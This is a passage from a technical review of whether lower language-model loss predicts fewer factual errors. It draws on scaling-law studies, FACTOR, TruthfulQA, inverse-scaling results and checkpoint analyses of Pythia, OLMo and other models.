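Researchers would like to use such curves to forecast the scores of large models from small ones. A scaling law is a formula for this kind of forecast. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, and proposed

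average error = ε − k × exp(−γ × loss)

where ε, k and γ are constants fitted separately for each collection. The error falls towards its lowest value as the loss decreases. From smaller models, the formula predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tests to within 0.05% to 2.94% of the true value, depending on the collection. For individual tests, the predictions were off by 2% to 82%. Even the best forecast of the average was fragile: when Gadre and colleagues left a 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, its error grew from 0.05% to 10.64%.

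Accuracy averaged over many tests tracks loss more closely than accuracy on a single test, because deviations on different tests partly cancel. But a user who cares about factual errors needs the relation to hold on the factual tests themselves.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the same models and sorted all 46 of Gadre and colleagues' tests by how scores changed with loss. Scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 tests (39%). On the other 28, as the loss fell, scores also fell, rose and then fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

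The tests behind this 39% cover reading comprehension, logic puzzles and common sense as well as knowledge, so the figure does not estimate how often loss predicts factual errors. Gadre and colleagues had left 29 of the tests out of their average because even their better models with 154 million parameters scored less than 10 percentage points above chance on them, and scores near chance can hardly follow a smooth curve. A test on which scores jump after a flat stretch also counts as irregular, although lower loss does eventually bring fewer errors. Still, the result shows that a regular relation cannot be assumed on a new test without checking. Du and colleagues checked two closed-book sets and found a regular relation on both.

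The disagreement between the two studies is smaller than it seems because they address different questions about the curve. Lourie and colleagues ask whether it is simple enough to extend from small models to large ones. Du and colleagues mainly ask whether models with equal loss have equal scores, whatever the curve's shape. In Du and colleagues' own MMLU results, models with equal loss do have equal scores, but nobody could have predicted the rise below a loss of 2.2 from the flat part of the curve.

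Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) repeat the 39% figure in *Small-Scale Experiments*, but they also assume that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and use it to justify comparing designs by loss alone. Even if it holds, a lower loss means fewer errors only on tests where accuracy keeps improving as loss falls.

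### Different training data, different curves

The condition about training data comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They examined more than 6,000 checkpoints and asked what determines the relation between a model's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to test questions. In each case, a curve of this form fitted well:

answer loss ≈ K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

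E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data can reach on the general text and on the answers, and K and κ set the steepness and shape of the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the curve moved. Changing the training data moved it a long way, while the tokenizer and architecture had little effect and model size, context length and optimizer settings had practically none.

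Their comparison of four models with about 420 million parameters shows the size of the effect. Two use Llama, a transformer architecture that looks back at every token, and two use Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead. FineWeb-Edu is web text selected for educational value, and C4 is a more general collection of web pages. The general loss is averaged over five collections of text, and the answer loss over five tests.

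| Model | Training data | General loss | Answer loss | Answer loss on MMLU | Answer loss on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

The two Llama models have the same general loss, but the one trained on educational text does much better on MMLU's exam questions. The one trained on C4 does slightly better on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Replacing Llama with Mamba affects these scores much less than replacing the training data.

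These figures are gold-answer losses too, and none of the tests measures closed-book recall of facts as TriviaQA does. The gap on MMLU may not reflect much knowledge. In the usual version of that test the answer is one of four letters, and a model that gave each letter equal probability would have a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, which is lower than any of the four values. The models trained on educational text may mainly have learned the format of exam answers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that the fitted curve described Mamba's answer loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, just as well as on other tests, although Mamba's accuracy on ARC-Challenge never rose above chance.

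Whether two models have equal loss depends on the evaluation text. On held-out FineWeb-Edu text, the Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a loss of 2.90, and the one trained on C4 has a loss of 3.29. On C4 text, the C4 model has the lower loss. Their losses are equal only when averaged over five collections.

The choice of reference text can also change which training data looks better. In the results that Lourie and colleagues reexamined, some models had trained on C4 and others on a broader collection called RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, the RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss on C4 text. When they compared the same CoQA scores with the models' loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored higher at a given loss.

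Loss is a weaker guide to factual errors across developers than within one model family, because different developers nearly always use different training data. This may help explain why perplexity and the FACTOR benchmark sometimes rank models differently. Even for models trained on the same data, loss may not be a reliable guide across all architectures. Neither Du and colleagues nor Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

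### Wide and narrow ranges of loss

Even within one family, the strength of the correlation depends on how far apart the losses are. Suppose that accuracy rises by b percentage points for each nat by which the loss falls, and that individual models scatter around this line with a standard deviation of σ points. If the losses themselves have a standard deviation of s, then

correlation = −b × s / √(b² × s² + σ²)

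If b = 50 and σ = 1, the correlation is −0.995 for models whose losses have a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, about as strong as the one for TriviaQA. For models with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, it is only −0.45. The relation between loss and accuracy is the same in both groups, but in the second the scatter is larger than the differences in accuracy that loss produces.

If the scatter also follows a normal distribution, the same assumptions are enough to calculate the chance that the model with the lower loss is more accurate.

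| Difference in loss (nats) | Expected difference in accuracy (points) | Chance that the lower-loss model is more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 96% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 76% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 64% |

The top row usually applies when a developer wants to know whether a model ten times larger will make fewer factual errors, while the bottom row may well apply when someone is choosing between two versions of the same model.

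The correlations that Du and colleagues report are consistent with scatter of this size. With a Pearson correlation of −0.994, accuracies typically lie 11% of their standard deviation away from the best-fit straight line. If the standard deviation across checkpoints were 15 points, that distance would be 1.6 points, though part of it could come from a slight bend in the true curve rather than scatter.

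Lourie and colleagues found that the relation between loss and accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, was visible only across a wide enough range of losses. Accuracy showed no trend in one collection of models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, but it clearly improved as loss fell in the models trained by Gadre and colleagues, whose losses covered a wider range.

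In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model with many passes over the same 75 million tokens, and tried to stop it from memorising them by altering the training examples. They replaced some tokens at random (noise), presented half of the texts backwards (reversal), and sometimes had the model predict a token further ahead than the next one (offset). They gave all eight versions of the model the same ordinary loss test on unaltered, held-out text, and measured accuracy as the average over five multiple-choice tests.

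| Alteration | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% noise, reversal and offset | 3.792 | 42.9% |
| Reversal and offset | 3.824 | 42.1% |
| 15% noise | 3.826 | 42.5% |
| Offset | 3.870 | 43.3% |
| 15% noise and reversal | 3.884 | 41.2% |
| 15% noise and offset | 3.909 | 41.2% |
| Reversal | 3.910 | 42.5% |
| None | 4.000 | 41.0% |

Of the eight versions, the unaltered one has the highest loss and the lowest accuracy. Loss predicts accuracy poorly among the other seven. The most accurate version has the fourth-lowest loss, and the version with reversal alone has the second-highest loss but ties for third in accuracy. The Spearman correlation between loss and accuracy is −0.59 for all eight versions and −0.38 without the unaltered one.

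Much of this disorder is probably chance. Guessing would average about 40% on these five tests, and every version scored within about 3 points of that. One of the tests, COPA, usually has only 100 questions, so each score on it has a standard error of about 5 points, which adds about 1 point of uncertainty to the average. Without COPA, the version with 15% noise would come first. For this reason, Chen and colleagues treat accuracy only as supporting evidence. None of the five tests measures closed-book recall, so the example illustrates the effect of a narrow range but provides little evidence about facts in particular.

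Model rankings on closed-book tests can change in the same way. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) compares three versions of a model that differ in one setting of the training objective. Between 125 billion and 500 billion training tokens, all three improved on TriviaQA from about 27% to between 46% and 48%, and they never differed by more than 1.5 points at the same stage. Their order reversed during this period. The version that started last finished first, with 47.7%, and the one that started first finished last, with 46.2%. The version that finished last on TriviaQA had the highest final score on NaturalQuestions, another closed-book set.

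Du and colleagues' TriviaQA test has 11,313 questions, so an accuracy of 47% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and differences of about that size between models can be partly due to chance. More questions and repeated training runs would reduce this random variation. They would not remove lasting differences between models, such as those due to training data, which can outweigh a small advantage in loss.

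## Model comparisons in which lower loss goes with more false answers

Even when lower loss correlates strongly with higher accuracy, in some pairs of models the one with lower loss is less accurate. In one pair, the model with slightly lower loss on Wikipedia text recalled fewer facts. In another set of comparisons, larger models repeated popular misconceptions more often than smaller ones. Assigning high probability to these misconceptions can lower a model's loss because they are common in human text.

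### True sentences against false variants

Muhlgay and colleagues designed the FACTOR benchmark because perplexity depends on many features of language besides facts. Their four-step procedure turns a collection of factual documents into a test.

1. Choose one sentence of at least ten words from each document as the true completion. Everything before it in the document serves as the prompt.
2. Have InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, write false versions with as few edits as possible. An edit may change a person or thing, an action, a time or place, the meaning of a pronoun, or the order or cause of events.
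3. Discard versions that do not contradict the original, according to a model trained to recognise contradictions, and versions that the smallest GPT-2 model finds much less probable.
4. Keep three false versions, of different kinds where possible.

For example, one passage ends by saying that a man named Donne became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985. One false version changes the year to 1987, and another says he declined the position. A model passes if it gives the true sentence a higher average log probability per token than all three false ones, so guessing would score 25%. The Wikipedia version has 2,994 items. In a manual check of 414 of its false sentences, 97.6% were false, but only 87.4% were self-consistent, so a model can give some of them a lower probability without having learned the fact.

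Muhlgay and colleagues tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families on FACTOR, ranging from 110 million to 66 billion parameters. Larger models generally scored higher within each family, but the best score on the Wikipedia version was only 58.0%. Perplexity on 300 of the Wikipedia articles correlated strongly with FACTOR accuracy, but two pairs of models did not fit the pattern. The four models in those pairs use essentially the same tokenizer, so their perplexities are comparable.

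| Model | Perplexity | Loss (nats) | FACTOR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 9.0 | 2.20 | 46.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 10.1 | 2.31 | 46.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | 7.4 | 2.00 | 53.5% |
| OPT-66B | 7.6 | 2.03 | 57.7% |

GPT-Neo-2.7B has a clearly lower loss than OPT-2.7B but practically the same accuracy. GPT-J-6B has a slightly lower loss than OPT-66B, yet its accuracy is 4.2 points lower. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so chance could easily explain the accuracy difference in the first pair but is unlikely to explain the difference in the second.

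### What GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B wrote

To see whether this difference also appears in free writing, Muhlgay and colleagues gave both models Wikipedia passages followed by the start of the next sentence, up to the point where the true and false versions diverge. In the example above, the models continued from "After completing his term, he". Annotators marked each continuation as true or false about the fact in question, or as neutral if it did not address that fact.

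For each model, the sample contained 100 cases in which the model preferred the true sentence to a false one and 100 in which it did not, with three continuations per case. Muhlgay and colleagues discarded 14.5% of the 1,200 continuations, mostly for bad formatting or because the two versions did not really contradict each other. They then weighted the two groups by how often each occurs in the benchmark.

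| Continuations | GPT-J-6B | OPT-66B |
|---|---|---|
| True | 10.0% | 17.7% |
| False | 30.5% | 28.4% |
| Neutral | 59.5% | 54.3% |
| True, as a share of true and false | 24.8% | 38.8% |

When the models addressed the fact, OPT-66B was right more often, which is consistent with its FACTOR score but not its perplexity. However, the share of all continuations that made false claims differed by only 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance with about 500 continuations per model. The main difference was that OPT-66B made more true claims and fewer neutral ones. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the model with lower loss recalled fewer facts, but weak evidence that it wrote more falsehoods.

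The FACTOR result for a fact also helped predict what the model would write about it. Where OPT-66B had preferred the true sentence, 46.6% of its relevant claims were true, compared with 4.6% where it had preferred the false one. More than half were false even in the first group, because a model that writes freely can produce many falsehoods besides the one in the test.

One clear reversal among 17 models is not much evidence, and all of these models date from 2022 or earlier. The gap in loss is only 0.03 nats, so other differences between the models could outweigh it. OPT-66B has eleven times as many parameters as GPT-J-6B, and their developers used different training data. Muhlgay and colleagues suggest that differences in training data are why the GPT-Neo family did best on Wikipedia and the OPT family did best on news. GPT-J-6B may predict the style and layout of Wikipedia articles better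 while OPT-66B retains more of their facts, but the experiment cannot separate these effects.

Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss had equal accuracy on trivia questions, but all of their models trained on the same mixture of text, so the reversal is consistent with their finding. The reversal also shows that someone choosing between two developers' models by a small difference in perplexity may pick the one that recalls fewer facts.

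### Questions that invite a misconception

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether models repeat falsehoods that people commonly believe. It used 817 questions on 38 subjects, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The questions include what happens if you smash a mirror and how long a goldfish's memory lasts.

They first tested questions on GPT-3-175B, the largest model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 "unfiltered" questions, which they did not test on the model.

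An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative. They graded the answers themselves, without seeing which model had produced them. The table divides each model's answers into three groups, and some of the percentages are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | False | True and informative | True but uninformative |
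|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350M | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% |
| GPT-3, 1.3B | 68.1% | 19.3% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3, 6.7B | 76.4% | 19.3% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3, 175B | 79.6% | 18.2% | 2.2% |
| GPT-Neo, 125M | 56.4% | 10.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3B | 62.1% | 16.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7B | 60.0% | 21.9% | 18.1% |
| GPT-J, 6B | 73.2% | 18.2% | 8.6% |

In both families, the largest model gave the most false answers. A person with internet access gave false answers to 6% of a sample of the questions.

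Much of the increase in false answers comes from larger models giving fewer answers that are true but uninformative. For the question about smashing a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the true but uninformative answer "You smash a mirror", while the largest gave the false answer that seven years of bad luck would follow. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of true but uninformative answers fell by about 21 points, while the share of true and informative answers rose by 4.

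A multiple-choice version removes this effect by comparing the probabilities a model gives to prepared true and false answers. Larger models still did worse. GPT-J-6B, for example, was 12% less truthful than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. However, no model did significantly better than guessing.

Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-3-175B with different prompts. Instructions to avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain reduced false answers from 79.6% to 41.9%. True and informative answers rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so most of the improvement came from abstention. A prompt with answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist raised false answers to 87.5%. The model's parameters were the same with all three prompts, so its loss on any reference text was also the same.

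### Ignorance and imitated falsehood

Lin and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a false answer. One is that the model has not learned its training text well enough. For example, when asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered "14812" instead of 152,643. Texts that contain this multiplication usually give the right product, so a model that predicted them better would make fewer such errors. The same applies when the training text states a person's birthplace correctly but the model has not retained it.

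The other reason is that the false answer is common in the training text. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood. A model that predicts the text better may give the false answer more often, so lower loss can mean more errors of this kind.

Suppose 70% of the texts that answer a question repeat a superstition and 30% give the truth. The table compares two models on these texts, treating each answer as a single token.

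| | Probability of the superstition | Probability of the truth | Loss (nats) | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.79 | True |
| Better model | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 | False |

The better model matches the distribution of the text exactly, so its excess loss is zero, and more training on the same text would not correct its errors. 70% of its answers are false when it samples them, and all of them are false with greedy decoding.

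Better prediction may also reduce imitated falsehoods when the context indicates what kind of text comes next. If most true answers in the training data come from medical reference works and most false ones from internet forums, a model can lower its loss by learning to distinguish the two. A prompt that resembles a reference work should then make the true answer more probable. Lower loss can therefore increase or reduce the error rate on such questions, depending on the prompt.

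Three of Lin and colleagues' results support imitation as an explanation. They changed one to three words in each question so that it no longer involved a misconception. GPT-3-175B answered that broomsticks can be used for flying, but that mops can be used to clean floors. Larger models did better on these control questions in every family. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference, so unusual phrasing was probably not the cause. On the original questions, larger models also gave more false answers in the GPT-Neo family, which had not been used to select the questions.

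Lin and colleagues accept that models may answer some questions falsely because of other weaknesses related to meaning, which neither test would reveal. They also compared models by size rather than measured loss. Size is a reasonable substitute for loss within a family of models trained on the same data, but comparing models by size does not directly test whether loss predicts errors.

### The effect of selecting questions against GPT-3

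Removing questions that GPT-3-175B answered correctly necessarily lowers its score. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, raises this objection but notes that GPT-J, GPT-2 and T5 show the same pattern as GPT-3.

Lin and colleagues also published separate results for the unfiltered questions, which show how much the selection of questions affects the scores. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and those for the filtered questions are calculated from the other published averages.

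| GPT-3 model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| 350M | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 1.3B | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 6.7B | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 175B | 0.14 | 0.28 |

GPT-3's score falls by half from the smallest model to the largest on the filtered questions, but only by a quarter on the unfiltered ones, where the largest model does slightly better than the one with 6.7 billion parameters. Filtering therefore made GPT-3's decline steeper but did not cause it. GPT-J-6B also scored lower than the smallest GPT-Neo model on the unfiltered questions (0.29 versus 0.38).

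The unfiltered questions are not a neutral sample either, because Lin and colleagues wrote them after seeing which questions GPT-3 got wrong. Both sets focus on misconceptions. A model with a higher error rate on them can still have a lower one on ordinary trivia, as the control questions show.

### How later models did on the same questions

Some of the first models to reverse the trend had more than ordinary pretraining. An Anthropic model improved with size at the largest scales after extra training that built a prompt for helpful, honest and harmless answers into its parameters. Lin and colleagues report that it followed the old trend without this training. *WebGPT* (2021) describes versions of GPT-3 that could search the web, and their share of true and informative answers rose with size. Gopher is better evidence about the effect of lower loss than either of these because it is a base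 model. It also improved with size at the largest scales on the multiple-choice version, though slowly. Its developers had filtered its training data more heavily for scientific sources, which may partly explain why its trend differed from GPT-3's.

Meta's LLaMA models are also base models, and they were graded on answers they wrote themselves. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that 33% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers were truthful, so 67% were false. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) reports the share of answers that were both true and informative, which rose from 29% at 7 billion parameters to 41% at 13 billion, 48% at 33 billion and 53% at 65 billion. At least 53% of the largest model's answers were therefore truthful, and at most 47% were false. In this family, the larger models, which also had lower loss, made fewer errors even on questions written to elicit misconceptions. Other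 language models graded the answers, so the percentages are less certain than those from human graders.

Models can improve more slowly on misconceptions than on general knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, although GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. The large improvement on TruthfulQA came after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. OpenAI did not check whether the data for this later training contained TruthfulQA questions. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), however, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average after such training, and most of the fall came from the initial training on example answers.

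*Safetywashing* (2024) compared multiple-choice TruthfulQA results with a score for general capability across many models. The correlation was 0.70 for base models and 0.81 for chat models, so more capable models usually chose the true answer more often, the opposite of the pattern from 2021. However, general capability is not the same as loss. The questions had also been public for three years, so some developers may have trained on them unintentionally.

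### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report on a contest for tasks on which models get worse as their training loss falls. They received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. They attribute the TruthfulQA result to models imitating undesirable patterns in their training data, and put only one of the winning tasks in the same category.

That task tests modus tollens, a rule of logic. One item states that if John has a pet, then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. The model must answer whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet. Small models almost always accepted such valid conclusions, while most larger ones rejected them. People often make the same mistake, so larger models might have learned it from human writing. But the correct answer to every item is "Yes", so a small model that always outputs "Yes" scores 100%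 without any reasoning. The task is therefore weak evidence that better prediction leads models to repeat human errors.

The other ten tasks involve different problems, such as instructions that conflict with memorised text or examples that suggest the wrong rule. They show that lower loss does not improve every ability, but they provide little evidence about factual errors.

Several of the trends also reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters on the 11 tasks. As model size increased, performance still worsened on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and improved on one. On modus tollens, accuracy was 100% at 1 billion parameters, 0% at 8 billion, 58% at 62 billion and 76% at 540 billion. Wei and colleagues cite earlier results on TruthfulQA as another example of a fall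 followed by a rise.

Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain both the intended task and an easier one that leads to the wrong answer. In their account, small models can do neither and so guess, medium-sized models do the easier one, and large models manage the intended one. For misconceptions, the easier task would be to repeat what people usually write, and the harder one to recognise that the question calls for a true answer. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

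Accuracy that falls as models get larger may also recover only partly. On a task that asks for an unfamiliar ending to a familiar saying, PaLM's accuracy was 55% at the smallest size and 40% at the largest. McKenzie and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse than guessing on this task too, although it was almost perfect on the modus tollens task.

### Where the trend stands in 2026

The results from LLaMA and later base models show that a larger model today will not necessarily repeat more misconceptions than a smaller one. But the cause that Lin and colleagues identified remains, because a base model still lowers its loss by giving a popular falsehood the probability it has in the training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation for inverse scaling in general: larger models may consistently choose a wrong answer if it is more probable as text than the right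 one.

Larger or more capable models do worse on some tasks, but the causes can differ. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable models' forecasts score better under one rule and worse under another that assesses the whole predicted distribution. It attributes the worse scores to overcommitment rather than distraction, and found no recovery in the most advanced models tested. Forecasts concern events that have not happened yet, so these errors are not failures to recall a fact or repetitions of a misconception.

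*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that larger models in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families were generally less consistent on tests of implication. If one statement implies a broader one, the broader one must be at least as probable. Larger models, however, gave the broader statements lower probabilities on average. A model can break this rule and still answer a factual question correctly.

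In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), models with at most 10 billion parameters did better than models with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems (7.7%). On those problems, the smaller models averaged 66.1% accuracy and the larger ones 41.5%. The gap is partly a result of selecting only problems on which the smaller models did better. A larger model can do worse on these problems and still make fewer errors overall.

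## Factual errors at successive points of one training run

Successive checkpoints of one training run share the same architecture, number of parameters, tokenizer and mixture of training text. They differ mainly in how much of that text the model has processed, and the loss falls as that amount grows. Models of different sizes also differ in capacity, and models from different developers usually differ in training data and tokenizer too, so differences in their error rates can have many causes besides loss.

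Comparing checkpoints far apart in training shows whether factual errors decline as loss falls. Neighbouring checkpoints have almost equal loss, so differences between them show how much the error rate varies when loss hardly changes.

Some training conditions change during a run. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Many also finish with mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully selected text, so checkpoints from before and after this change have been trained on different mixes of data.

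### Lists that run out of correct answers

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) examined what models write when they run out of facts. They used checkpoints of two families of open models, Pythia (6.9 and 12 billion parameters) and OLMo (1 and 7 billion). They wrote 95 questions with short, well-known answers, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. No question has more than 15 correct answers, but the prompt introduces a list of 25 and ends with the number 1, so that the model continues the list.

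The models answered with greedy decoding. A program marked each entry as correct or false the first time it appeared in a list, and marked every later copy as repeated. For example, one model's list of 25 planets in the solar system contained the following entries.

| Type of entry | Number | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | Mercury to Neptune |
| False | 5 | Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta, Juno |
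| Repeated | 12 | Vesta, Ceres, Pallas and Juno, several times each |

After 2 to 4 billion training tokens, Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself. With more training, it repeated itself less and gave more correct entries, but also more false ones. Pythia-12B and the two OLMo models changed similarly.

Larger models, like later checkpoints, repeated fewer entries and produced more false ones. In a version of the test that did not specify the number of answers, the average number of repeated entries fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as the Pythia models got larger, while the number of false ones rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

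### Lost knowledge or different behaviour?

Correct entries became more common along with false ones, so the rise in false entries does not mean that the model was losing facts. Once a model has named all eight planets, it can only repeat itself, add something false or stop, and base models rarely stop. Suppose two checkpoints fill a list of 25 entries as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Checkpoint | Correct | False | Repeated |
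|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| Late | 6 | 9 | 10 |

The late checkpoint recalls three times as many facts, but it also states nine different falsehoods instead of one.

Ivgi and colleagues also asked models about subjects that do not exist, such as the manga drawn by the invented "Haru Tanemura". These questions have no correct answers, so recall of facts cannot explain differences between models. New falsehoods made up about 15% of answers from Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones, which repeated themselves less. This comparison is between model sizes, but it supports the view that the models' behaviour changed when they had no correct answer to give.

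The number of falsehoods can change while the parameters stay the same, as it did with different prompts for TruthfulQA. Raising the sampling temperature makes a model choose less probable tokens more often. At higher temperatures, Pythia-12B repeated itself less but gave more false entries and fewer correct ones.

Ivgi and colleagues then showed the base models three short lists that ended when complete. Pythia and OLMo models stopped only slightly more often than before and still produced an average of more than seven false entries per list. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models ended the list much more often by changing the subject.

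The result also depends on counting each repeated falsehood only once. In the list of planets, 17 of the 25 entries are false, but only 5 count as false because the other 12 are repeats. An early checkpoint that writes the same wrong answer 20 times adds just one to the count. The experiment therefore shows a rise in the number of *different* falsehoods, and the total number of false entries may have risen less or even fallen. Even so, a reader will more easily notice that a list repeats itself than that it contains nine plausible inventions.

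This result is compatible with a falling error rate on ordinary trivia questions. A model can't repeat earlier answers when a question asks for only one, so a wrong answer counts as an error at any stage of training.

### Swings between neighbouring checkpoints

Errors need not change smoothly during a run. In *Hallucination Detox*, Mohammadzadeh, Guerra and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters at 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. Scores for self-contradiction and question answering kept fluctuating until the end of training, even after the loss had levelled off. The best question-answering scores came before the final checkpoint. Self-contradiction is only indirect evidence of factual errors, though, because a model can give the same false answer every time without contradicting itself.

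Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found much larger swings in the newer models OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). In one test, they give the model claims that are obviously true or obviously false, each with the correct label, and then ask about a claim whose truth is less obvious.

| Set | A labelled claim in the prompt | A claim to judge | Correct label |
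|---|---|---|---|
| 287 surprising truths | The Renaissance began in Japan (False) | Silver is a better conductor of electricity than copper | True |
| 277 common misconceptions | Crocodiles are reptiles (True) | Frogs are reptiles | False |

The prompt contains 8 labelled claims for the surprising truths and 100 for the misconceptions. Wen and colleagues check whether the model gives a higher probability to "True" or "False", without having it generate text, and average the accuracy over four random selections of labelled claims.

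In both model families, accuracy repeatedly rose and fell between nearby checkpoints. A related test with simple subtraction problems shows how large such swings can be. Each prompt gives example problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, then a problem whose correct answer breaks the sequence. OLMo 3 32B solved 81% of these problems after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The model probably continued the sequence at the middle checkpoint and did the arithmetic at the other two, since it is unlikely to have lost the ability to subtract and regained it within 40 billion tokens.

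Meanwhile, the training loss looked stable. So did accuracy on ten common datasets, which included questions of general knowledge.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

The scoring method could exaggerate the swings. If the probability of the correct label drops from 0.51 to 0.49 on every claim, accuracy falls from 100% to 0% although the model has hardly changed. Wen and colleagues therefore also measured the probability of the correct label minus that of the incorrect one. This difference swung too, so the probabilities themselves must have changed considerably.

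The swings might also come from each small batch of training text pushing the model back and forth. To test this, researchers took checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B, restored the saved state of the training algorithm and trained for one more step with different batch sizes and learning rates, some of them very high. The probabilities on their tests barely changed, so the swings must build up over many steps.

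If the swings were random movement around a stable average, averaging the parameters of several checkpoints should remove most of them. Wen and colleagues averaged five consecutive checkpoints and repeated the tests with number and letter sequences, but not the tests with claims about facts. The swings on the sequence tests became smaller but did not disappear.

A change in the data mixture is not the cause either, since all the checkpoints come from the main stage of pretraining, which uses randomly shuffled text. Wen and colleagues suggest that simple habits, such as continuing a sequence, compete with more general methods for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training text determines which the model uses. In a small experiment, they continued training from one checkpoint on text selected to favour either the habit or the arithmetic. Each selection stabilised the behaviour it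 was meant to favour, while randomly chosen text stabilised neither. This supports their explanation for the subtraction test but does not show that it applies to factual claims.

Such differences can matter after further training. Wen and colleagues picked two checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same additional training in mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. They chose these two checkpoints because their results differed greatly, so the gap is not typical of neighbouring checkpoints.

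### How a prompt affects recall

A model can mislabel a surprising truth even when it has learned the fact. All the labelled claims in the prompt fit two rules: answer "True" if a claim is true, or answer "True" if it sounds true. A model that follows the second rule will label the sentence about silver "False", even if it would correctly name silver as the better conductor when asked directly.

A general preference for one label could also cause swings. The correct label is always "True" in the set of surprising truths and always "False" in the set of misconceptions, so a checkpoint that leans towards "False" will do badly on the surprising truths and well on the misconceptions, regardless of which facts it has learned. The test measures how the model interprets the prompt as well as which facts it can recall. The stable results on knowledge questions make a sudden loss of many facts unlikely.

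Another test by Wen and colleagues separates these two things a little better. The prompt contains about a hundred questions, answered as a historical figure would answer them but without the figure's name, and the model then has to answer more questions in that role. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo 3 32B identified Adolf Hitler about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that also required knowing a fact about him, such as his doctor's name, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. There were only five test questions per person, so a change on one question could move the score by up to 20 points.

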